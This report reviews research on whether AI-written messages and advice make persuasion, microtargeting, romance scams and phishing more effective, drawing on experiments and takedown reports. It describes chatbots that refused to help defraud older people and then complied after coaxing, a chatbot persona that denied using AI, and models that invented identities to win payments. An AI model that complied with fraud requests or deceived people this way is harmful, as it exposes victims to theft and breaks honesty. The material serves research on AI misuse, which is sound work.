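### Picking an advertisement for each viewer

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) imitated a campaign that tests its advertisements before using them. They made video advertisements about two policies, an immigration bill and a universal basic income, and showed them to more than 23,000 people (MIT News, *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*). They then used a computer model to work out from the results which advertisements worked on which kinds of people.

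Over 5,000 more people then saw either the advertisement that had done best overall, one chosen at random, or one that the model picked for them using between one and four personal characteristics. Picking by a single characteristic, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. If the best advertisement raised support by 3 points, the targeted one would raise it by about 5. Using more characteristics did not increase the benefit. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign.

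The 70 percent gain is large, but a small operator would struggle to reproduce it because it came from measuring the reactions of 23,000 people. A chatbot can offer only general information about what conservatives or pensioners like. Political professionals rely on similar knowledge, and it doesn't seem to help them much. Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* quotes researchers who found that experts have only a limited ability to predict what will persuade, though the company has a commercial interest in message testing. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, suspects that young, cosmopolitan campaign staff assume that what works on them will work on swing voters.

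The result for a single characteristic is more favorable to a beginner. If targeting by party alone provides all the benefit, an operator who knows only that the audience is conservative would gain nothing from knowing more about it.

### Matched, mismatched and generic messages

Language models made it possible to write a new message for each reader instead of choosing one from a prewritten set. Early experiments on this used models that are now very old, and the results seemed to contradict each other.

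In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) asked people for up to nine facts about themselves, such as their age and politics. GPT-4 then wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some people got a message that fitted their own details, some got one that fitted the wrong details, and some got a generic one. The figures below show how much each kind of message moved opinion, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

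| Issue | Generic message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Messages tailored to the reader did 1.4 points worse on average than the generic message. The published figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly minus 3.6 to plus 0.8 points, so a small gain is possible but a large one is unlikely. Adding more personal facts didn't help either.

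The NATO row largely explains why other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. Tailored messages were 4.7 points more persuasive than wrongly tailored ones but 2.8 points less persuasive than generic ones, and both differences were statistically significant. A researcher who compared tailored messages only with wrongly tailored ones would have concluded that microtargeting works.

Most of the positive studies compared matched messages with mismatched ones. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, 120 people compared iPhone advertisements that GPT-3 had written for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. Each additional standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference for the extravert's advertisement that was 0.40 standard deviations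 stronger (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.63). Across all seven studies, 20 of the 33 effects tested were significant. Matz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate how much matching helps from how much mismatching hurts.

Their last study did include generic advertisements. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people who had already completed a personality questionnaire. People who first saw a personalised advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay 117 dollars more for the trip than people who first saw a generic one. The published figures imply an interval of about 7 to 226 dollars, so the true gain could be anything from trivial to very large. The gain for Nike trainers was 5 dollars and not statistically significant.

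*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies in Britain, one with 440 people and three with about 800 each. Participants rated the persuasiveness of ten political advertisements on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers scored each advertisement for its appeal to people who are open to new experiences, and measured how far that score was from the reader's openness. They did not include generic advertisements. With real Facebook advertisements, ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for each standard deviation of mismatch. With versions that ChatGPT had rewritten to suit people high or low in openness, they fell by 0.03 (interval 0.02 to 0.04). With GPT-3's versions, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

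Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but argue that they matter at scale. In their simulation, moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people out of 100,000. But they count people as persuaded when their rating of the advertisement passes the middle of the scale, which is a much smaller change than switching a vote.

So the studies disagree less than they seem to. A message written for the wrong kind of person is often less persuasive than one written for the right kind, but a good generic message may be as persuasive as the well-targeted one. The generic message is the right comparison for fake personas, because an operator without advice on tailoring would post something generic, not something tailored to the wrong people.

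Later work mostly supports the sceptics. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that microtargeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who are sceptics themselves, don't rule out that AI can personalise well. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, they expect targeting to have some advantage with other methods and better models.

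They also suggest why GPT-4's tailoring may have failed. The model may have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or it may have treated all Democrats as one typical Democrat and produced stereotypes that put real Democrats off. But Emily Hart, with her guns and beer, was a heavily stereotyped persona, and this seems to have helped. One likely reason is that the persona could succeed even if it put off most conservatives, as long as a few subscribed, whereas a survey also counts the people a message annoys.

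Telling people that a message is tailored makes little difference to how well the tailoring works. In one of the studies by Matz and colleagues, matching advertisements to personality worked about as well whether or not people knew that an AI had written them for particular personalities. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements and also found that the tailored ones kept their advantage. If tailoring does help a persona, labeling its posts as tailored probably won't cancel the benefit.

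### Tailoring a conversation

Tailoring should work better in a conversation than in an advertisement, since a chatbot can respond to what the other person says. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents, both human and AI, received personal details about the participant. The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 percent higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these details than when it was a person (95 percent interval 26.0 to 160.7 percent).

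That figure combines the effects of two changes, replacing a human opponent with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 personal details. News reports often attribute all of it to personalisation. To measure the effect of the details alone, researchers have to give them to a chatbot in some conversations and withhold them in others.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They personalised the conversations in three ways: by telling the model what the person thought and why, by training it on conversations that included personal data, and by using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Across all three, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than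 a point. They estimated the effect without personalisation at 8.5 points, so personalisation made the models about 5 percent more persuasive.

| Study | What the tailored message competed with | What tailoring added | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | The best single advertisement | Up to 70% more effect | Varied widely by policy |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A generic message | −1.4 points | About −3.6 to 0.8 |
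| Hackenburg and Margetts | A wrongly tailored message | 1.7 points | About −0.6 to 4.1 |
| Matz and colleagues, trip to Rome | A generic advertisement | $117 more for the trip | About $7 to $226 |
| Matz and colleagues, trainers | A generic advertisement | $5 more for the shoes | About −$2 to $12 |
| Simchon and colleagues, ChatGPT | A worse match, by one standard deviation | 0.03 on the rating | 0.02 to 0.04 |
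| Salvi and colleagues | A human opponent | 81% higher odds of agreement | 26% to 161% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | The same approach without personal data | 0.43 points | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The last row deserves the most weight because it comes from by far the largest study and isolates the effect of the personal data. It is also compatible with Hackenburg and Margetts's apparently negative result, whose interval includes a gain of 0.43 points.

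Other choices mattered more than personalisation. A model told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart, about eight times the benefit of personalisation. An operator could therefore gain more by switching to a newer chatbot than by learning about the person they are messaging.

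Some advice that seems sensible made the models less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, did significantly worse than the bare instruction. A consultant, or a chatbot acting as one, might well recommend moral reframing.

Chatbots have also shifted voters' choice of candidate, which is harder to move than their view of a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a chatbot that supported one candidate. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, far more than a typical video advertisement. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found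 that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Coaching a person or letting the model write

Most of these experiments show what a model can do when it writes the messages. An operator could instead write the messages and ask the model for advice. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested both, although their aim was to compare AI with skilled people. They collected 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants, whom they didn't tell whether their partner was a human or a machine.

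AI was more persuasive than every group of people tested. Ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, and AI moved it 8.2 points more than they did (interval 6.7 to 9.7). Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, researched them for eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI still beat them by 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 6.1).

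Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours, using the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could chat with it, read its instructions and see how far each of their past conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. It is hard to imagine much better advice on how to argue. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is not statistically significant.

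When the researchers limited the AI's messages to about 50 words and delayed them by about a minute and a half, as long as the debaters took, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation instead of 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. So the AI's advantage apparently came from the volume of material it could write, which supports the view that easily produced content matters more than advice.

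Coaching might help a beginner more than a world-class debater, who has less to learn. But the debaters beat the ordinary workers by 3.6 points, which suggests a rough limit on what a beginner could gain, even if advice made them as good as an elite debater. A beginner who let the AI write instead would gain 8.2 points.

Because the researchers had already chosen whom the debaters would talk to, this comparison covers only advice on how to argue, not on whom to approach.

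### Choosing whom to address

Tailoring changes what an operator tells a group of people, while audience selection changes which group the operator addresses. Gemini advised Sam to do both. Making the persona conservative was tailoring, and choosing older conservative men over men in general was audience selection. Nearly all the experiments above test only tailoring, because the researchers assigned messages to people who had signed up for a paid survey.

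Choosing the audience can have a much larger effect than tailoring the message, because audiences differ much more than versions of a message do. In the American part of the study by Lin and colleagues, Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris, while Harris supporters moved a little over 2 points towards Trump, according to the website Brewminate. In Canada and Poland, voters moved about 10 points. Campaigns and candidates also differed between countries, so the audience isn't the only possible explanation. Still, the effect in Canada and Poland was about two and a half times as large as the effect on Trump supporters, while personalisation raised the effect by about 5 percent.

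Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, found a similar difference within one country. In an online experiment during the 2020 election, participants saw one of five advertisements against Joe Biden, chosen either at random or by a model that predicted which would work on them. Targeting made no difference on average among partisans, but among voters without a party it raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 points.

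The best audience also depends on the operator's aim. *Political influence through microtargeting*, by Eldar and Hidir, mathematically models a politician who chooses which voters to reach on social media. With realistic figures, the best strategy was to target groups that favour the opponent, which helps explain negative campaigning. A persona that sells subscriptions instead needs people who already like what it stands for. A chatbot's advice to target loyal conservatives is therefore good for someone like Sam, but may be bad for a propagandist who wants to change votes.

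Advertising research comes closer to a small operator's situation, because people aren't paid to look at Facebook advertisements. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues ran three campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They used people's Facebook likes to find audiences who probably had a particular trait, such as extraversion or openness to new experiences. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or generic ones.

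These real purchases are more convincing evidence than ratings. But "up to" refers to the best results, and the comparison includes mismatched advertisements, as in the studies of 2024. Facebook's software also selects which members of an audience see an advertisement, so the groups may have differed in more than personality. The campaigns tested how well an advertisement fitted its audience, so they don't show how much an operator would gain by selling the same thing to different people.

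*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by its effect on those who do. Tailoring a message mostly improves acceptance, while choosing its audience can also increase the share of people who receive it, because some groups are easier to reach. The operators in Veles found this when they counted conservative Facebook groups.

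Tappin, in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), argues that how many people see a message usually matters more than how persuasive it is. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely ten times as persuasive as average ones. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) studied 617 campaign advertisements and found that their persuasiveness differed only slightly, though enough to matter to a campaign. The number of views can vary far more, as it did among the six tweets in OpenAI's "Fish Food" case.

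This argument weakens the case for tailoring, but other advice could still help. If a chatbot correctly told a beginner which group shares posts most eagerly, the beginner could gain far more than the 5 percent that personalisation adds. The experiments on persuasion can't show how often a chatbot would be right.

The platform may find the answer to that question anyway when an operator is selling subscriptions. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that Facebook can keep improving its targeting for ordinary products because it learns who buys them, while political campaigns rarely find out whose vote they changed. An operator who sells something through a persona gets some of the same feedback from sales, so a better first guess from a chatbot helps less. A political operator gets little feedback and depends more on the first guess, but is also less likely to discover that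 a chatbot's advice was wrong.

### Paid attention, ratings and fading effects

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to see the message. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants were paid about £12 an hour and talked about politics for a median of 14 minutes. Strangers on Instagram give a message much less time. Suppose a persona messages 10,000 people and 100 of them stay for a conversation of that length. If it moves those 100 people by 13 points each and the rest not at all, the average shift across all 10,000 is 0.13 points.

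Measuring persuasion by asking people what they think is also a problem, especially when they are asked whether an advertisement was persuasive. Simchon and colleagues defend such ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which the ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but that means they account for only about a sixth of the variation in the other measure. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an advertisement or political speech, matching raised its ratings but had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay or donate.

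Real money provides a better test. In their final study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral conversation. Claude increased it by 21.3 pence, which was 14.7 pence more than the canvassers (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The appeal was honest, though, and donating part of an unexpected pound to a famous charity is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

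Most of the effect on opinions also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, after a median of 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

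A persuasive effect that fades is a much bigger problem for a propagandist than for a fraudster. A propagandist has to reach people shortly before election day or make the effect last until then, while a fraudster needs it to last only until the victim pays, which is when Claude's effect on donations was largest. But romance scammers ask for money repeatedly over weeks or months and talk to the victim throughout. Those conversations might renew the effect each time or gradually make the victim suspicious, and an experiment that measures a single conversation can't show which.

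## Do AI-written conversations win more trust and money?

A scammer who uses a fake persona to take a stranger's savings has to win that person's trust, keep it for weeks and then get them to pay. Experiments on political opinion don't measure any of this. The closest evidence is in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a December 2025 study of romance-baiting scams, in which an invented friend or lover gradually steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed people who had worked in these scams, then tested whether an AI could win more trust than a human over a week of conversation.

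### How scam compounds use ChatGPT

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers spoke to 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom traffickers had forced into scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

The work has three stages, much like OpenAI's ping, zing and sting. Workers first message large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. They then spend weeks or months building trust before handing the account to a senior specialist, who gets the victim to invest. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on the first two stages. The rest took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

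The workers make few important decisions, because managers give them training, scripts and a detailed playbook. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry, a job that most men wouldn't ask much about. A beginner working alone might ask a chatbot to choose a character like this.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said their operations used ChatGPT every day.

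| Use of AI in the compounds | How common | Type of help |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a draft in a particular tone, such as that of an upper-class professional | Routine | Content |
| Translating messages | Routine | Content |
| Drafting a reply from the chat history | Routine | Content, with a little advice |
| Swapping faces on short video calls | Routine | Content |
| Varying the opening message | Emerging | Content |
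| Sharing instructions to the model that have worked well | Emerging | Advice, but from managers |
| Helping one worker chat with several victims at once | Emerging | Content and automation |

Drafting a reply from the whole conversation involves some advice, because the model selects whether to sympathise, joke or change the subject. A supervisor also told one worker that AI now wrote the scripts. Writing a script is closer to giving advice than writing a single reply, because a script guides many workers through many conversations. But the study doesn't describe anyone asking ChatGPT whom to target or what persona to play.

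This only weakly supports the view that cheap content matters most, because the compounds already had playbooks and little need for a chatbot's advice. The playbooks are also some evidence for the opposing view. The syndicates spend weeks training beginners, so they evidently think beginners need a lot of guidance, and someone working alone has no manager to provide it.

### A week of chatting with a human and an AI

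The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extra software delayed its replies, added small typing mistakes and restarted conversations that had stalled. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, but kept the conversation platonic.

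Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished. They rated the AI higher on a combined measure of trust (p = 0.007), meaning a gap this large would appear in about 7 of 1,000 such experiments if there were no real difference. The AI was clearly ahead on emotional trust and feelings of connection, but its lead on perceived reliability was not statistically significant.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human 18 percent (about four). The study reports this difference as statistically significant, but with so few people, that depends on how many of the four also installed the AI's app. If all four did, six people installed only the AI's app, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3 times in 100. If even one of the four refused the AI, the figure would rise to about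 7 in 100, above the usual cutoff of 5.

The requests also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier, when it talked about helping a friend improve it. The human recommended a puzzle app under a different pretext. Some people may have preferred a productivity app. The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team, so installing an app they suggested probably felt much safer than installing one suggested by a stranger.

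The result for trust is more convincing, but differences in effort may explain part of it. The volunteers sent the AI 70 to 80 percent of all their messages. The humans it competed with were university staff who chatted as part of their ordinary jobs and may not have been very eager to make small talk with strangers. The researchers point out that real scammers have months of practice and work under threat, so they would probably do better than the staff. Real scammers also already use ChatGPT to write, so a syndicate would gain less from replacing them with an AI than the experiment suggests.

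After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Several volunteers had briefly suspected the AI during the week but believed its denials. One asked the AI persona whether he was using AI to write his answers, and accepted his explanation that he was typing between work projects. A victim with savings at stake might ask more questions or consult a relative, which the volunteers had agreed not to do until the study ended.

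The experiment doesn't test advice, because both partners received their agendas in advance. The volunteers had also agreed to talk, so the experiment leaves out first contact, when most strangers ignore the message.

### Clicks on phishing emails

Phishing emails trick people into opening a link or revealing information such as a password. They are easier to study than romance scams because researchers can count clicks and send anyone who clicks to a harmless page.

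*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early experiment with 112 people. Between 19 and 28 percent clicked on generic phishing emails, and 30 to 44 percent clicked on emails that GPT-4 wrote without the V-Triad, a set of rules for exploiting readers' habits and biases. When people wrote the emails by hand using the V-Triad, 69 to 79 percent clicked.

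The gap had closed by the end of that year. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, lightly edited to get past filters | 12% |
| One email by human experts | 54% |
| Personal emails researched and written by AI | 54% |
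| The same, with human corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true difference between the AI and the experts could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction, but both did far better than the spam. The AI's instructions included persuasion principles that the researchers had chosen, so its score partly reflects human expertise. It also wrote to each person about their own work, while the experts sent everyone the same invitation to join a research project. An operator can gain a lot from knowing the audience as a group. The experts' email did as well as the AI's because they knew that the readers were mostly students and researchers, and that such people want research positions.

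The AI's clearest advantage was its low cost. It researched each person and wrote to them for around four cents, a task that took the researchers about 34 minutes by hand.

These models are very old, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with 2026 models and real targets. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked, because testing the emails on real targets would raise "substantial ethical concerns". A target with a full inbox may still not open an email that looks convincing in a survey.

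### Older volunteers and willing chatbots

Reuters ran a test closer to real fraud in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). Its reporters used chatbots to write several dozen phishing emails aimed at older Americans and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Heiding then sent one to three of them to each of 108 older volunteers in California, who knew only that they were in a study about emails. About 11 percent of the volunteers clicked.

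The Reuters article compares this 11 percent with the 5.8 percent success rate that the security company Proofpoint found for test emails its clients sent to their employees. The 11 percent is a share of people and the 5.8 percent is a share of emails, so the AI emails were not necessarily twice as effective. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5 percent per email, which is slightly below Proofpoint's figure. Employees and pensioners may also react differently. The Reuters test shows that AI emails can fool older people, but not that they do so more often than emails written by people, because the test included none.

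The test is better evidence of how readily chatbots helped. Six leading chatbots mostly refused when the reporters said openly that they wanted to defraud pensioners, but all six complied after a little coaxing or a weak excuse. Their responses were also inconsistent. Grok refused to write an email asking older people for their life savings, then wrote one a few minutes later in a new chat. In 240 trials run by Heiding and Lermen, Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. Google said it had retrained Gemini after Reuters contacted it.

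The reporters asked for advice as well as emails. Gemini suggested times when older people were most likely to read their email, and a fraud specialist at AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, said these times seemed to match what victims report. Four of the chatbots gave detailed advice on running a whole campaign. DeepSeek suggested sending victims to a real charity's website afterwards so that they would take longer to realise what had happened.

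Nobody tested whether this advice would have made a campaign more successful. Some of it was available elsewhere, since Heiding and colleagues took their sending times from a published book about phishing. Mai and colleagues found that the amount of help a supposed fraudster got depended heavily on the model and hardly at all on whether the user was a lone amateur or part of an organised group. So a beginner probably gets much the same answers as a syndicate, but has less experience to judge them by.

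Chatbot developers will find romance scams harder to stop than phishing, because each message looks like ordinary friendship. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three companies' content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations. Meta's filter flagged 2 percent of them, compared with 97.6 percent of tax-scam conversations. On inspection, every flag on the romance-baiting conversations from all three filters was a mistake, such as treating a harmless compliment as harassment.

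### From a click to a payment

These experiments measure steps on the way to a payment, and the steps differ greatly in what they cost the victim.

| Study | What people did | With AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicked a link | 54% | 54% for experts, 12% for spam |
| Heiding and Lermen | Clicked a link | 11% | None |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Installed a harmless app | 46% | 18% for trained staff |
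| Hackenburg and colleagues | Gave away part of a £1 bonus | 21.3 pence more than after a neutral chat | 6.6 pence more for professional canvassers |

Clicking takes a second and seems to risk nothing, and installing an app takes a minute. The donors gave real money, but at most a pound. None of the participants sent their savings to a stranger, and no ethics committee would let researchers arrange that.

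When Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate a phisher's profits, they found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to a payment. They instead borrowed figures from legal online marketing, where between 0.6 and 7.9 percent of visitors buy something. If 1,000 people received the AI's emails, 54 percent clicked, and each victim yielded the 136 dollars that the researchers assumed, the phisher would make about 440 dollars at the lowest rate and 5,800 dollars at the highest. The income therefore varies thirteenfold with a rate that nobody has measured, much more than it would plausibly vary between a good email and a slightly better one.

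A third party can also stop a payment after the deception has worked. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on one of the test emails, told Reuters that he had recently given his card details to real scammers who claimed he owed a delivery fee. His bank blocked the $200 charge.

The donation experiment is still the best evidence that AI's advantage can extend to money. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pence larger. AI was therefore better mainly at getting larger gifts from willing people, which would suit a scammer who asks the same victim repeatedly. In the team's political conversations, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (correlation 0.05), and a persona's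 invented life story is even harder to check than a claim about politics.

*I Do Intend to Deliver*, from November 2026, simulates a scam through to payment. Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure had ten current models play a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. Of 1,200 conversations, 61 percent ended in payment, and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. Squire warns against applying these rates to people, since her instructions had made most of the buyers easy to persuade.

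The most suspicious buyers, who wanted to know the seller's identity, paid in only 21 percent of the conversations in which the model agreed to play the seller. Kimi K3 convinced many of them by inventing a name and phone number. Squire had already given the sellers the item, the price and a fallback offer of half the fee up front and half on delivery. The models supplied the conversation and some improvised lies, so their help was again much closer to content than to strategic advice.

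### One person without a compound

A person working alone can gain proportionally far more from automated conversation than a syndicate can. At 15 minutes a day per victim, as in the WhatsApp experiment, one person can handle about 32 conversations in an eight-hour day. The roughly 260 workers in the Myanmar division could handle more than 8,000. An AI that handled another 1,000 would multiply the lone operator's capacity by more than 30 but add only about 12 percent to the division's. Insiders also said that trafficked workers still cost less than using a model to run the conversations. A lone operator has no workers to replace, and automation saves their own time.

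The extra capacity helps little if few people write to the persona. If only 40 strangers ever do, an AI lets its operator answer just eight more of them. The compounds find people to talk to by buying phone numbers and identities in bulk and messaging huge numbers of people.

The last stage, taking the money, is harder. Insiders said syndicates trust only their most skilled staff with it, because a mistake can waste weeks of work. These specialists have to handle a victim's doubts as they arise, while colleagues run the fake investment platform and launder the proceeds. The website is no great obstacle, since one worker had heard that a copy of such a platform cost little more than 200 dollars. It is much harder for one person to receive a large transfer without being traced or losing it to a bank's fraud checks.

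Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, show how slowly the high-value version moves. They built an AI that posed as a victim and let real scammers find it. One scammer made small talk for five days before asking to move to WhatsApp, then brought up Bitcoin by mentioning a magazine article, and on day 12 pressed the "victim" to install a fake trading app. The conversation lasted 28 days without any payment. The WhatsApp experiment lasted seven days, and by that point in the conversation this scammer had not yet asked for anything that cost money.

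Spokoyny and colleagues note that quicker scams generally take less than $2,000 from each victim, while slow ones can take hundreds of thousands. A lone operator will probably find smaller sums easier to collect, especially by selling something that looks legal. The student behind Emily Hart had no launderers, but the subscription site Fanvue processed his payments and answered some of his customers automatically. Someone asking for a victim's life savings could not earn money from automated conversation in this way.

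Advice might help a lone operator most in the final stage, when a victim hesitates and no senior specialist is available to take over. None of these experiments tested advice for that stage.

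## What takedown reports show about reach and earnings

Real scammers and propagandists go much further than any experiment can, and when they use a chatbot, the company that runs it has a record. OpenAI and Anthropic ban some of these users and publish takedown reports describing what they were doing. The companies write these reports to warn others about threats, not to measure how much the AI helped, but the reports are the closest thing to field evidence on what AI advice achieves.

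The tables below cover 30 operations from eight reports, five by OpenAI and three by Anthropic. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) in June 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI: an update* (2025) in October 2025 and its next report in February 2026. Later in 2026 it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), on two Chinese campaigns, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). Anthropic's reports are *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and its September 2026 report.

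Seven of the operations were small or possibly small. The last column gives each operation's category on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six. A dash means there was no rating.

| Case | Operator | Aim | Advice from the AI | Content from the AI | Reach or money | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: Kenya | One person | Politics, retail marketing | None reported | Batches of 50 posts | Fake accounts and local influencers only | 1 |
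| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: Bangladesh | One person | Politics | None reported | Invented news | Videos on several channels, no wider audience found | 3 |
| OpenAI, Feb. 2026: No Bell | One user with a manager | Politics | None reported | Articles, posts | 53 articles under a false name | 4 |
| Anthropic, Apr. 2025: influence for hire | One "actor", possibly a firm | Politics for clients | Which posts to like, share or answer | Replies, personas | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts | – |
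| Anthropic, Apr. 2025: recruitment fraud | Size not stated | Fraud | None reported | Messages, interview questions | No confirmed victims | – |
| OpenAI, Oct. 2025: Nigerian investment scam | Size not stated | Fraud | How to reach wealthy people with advertisements | Probably messages and web pages | Not reported | – |
| Anthropic, Aug. 2025: Telegram bot | Service for other scammers | Romance fraud | None reported | Replies, images | Over 10,000 monthly users, earnings unknown | – |

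The other 23 belonged to firms, organised criminals, political groups or suspected state networks. They are too large to show what one person could do, but they help in judging whether operators who get advice from a language model tend to be more successful.

| Case (too large) | Operator | Aim | Advice from the AI | Content from the AI | Reach or money | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
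| OpenAI, Feb. 2026: Date Bait | Scam centre | Fraud | Technical and business questions | Advertisements, messages | Perhaps thousands of dollars a day | – |
| OpenAI, Feb. 2026: False Witness | Scam network | Fraud | None reported | Translations, false documents | Perhaps thousands of dollars a victim | – |
| OpenAI, June 2025: Wrong Number | Scam network | Fraud | None reported | Translations, job offers | Some victims paid, total unknown | – |
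| Anthropic, Sept. 2026: dating apps | App studio | Fraud | None reported | Conversations | 25,000 users in two weeks | – |
| OpenAI, June 2025: High Five | Marketing firm | Politics for clients | Themes for replies | Short comments | Fewer than ten reactions a comment | 2 |
| OpenAI, Oct. 2025: Stop News | Probably a marketing firm | Politics | None reported | Articles, video scripts | 87 to 63,300 views a TikTok video | 2 |
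| OpenAI, Feb. 2026: Trolling Stone | Network including a hired operator | Defence of an alleged cult leader | How to carry out instructions | Articles, comments | Regional news sites, few Facebook reactions | 4 |
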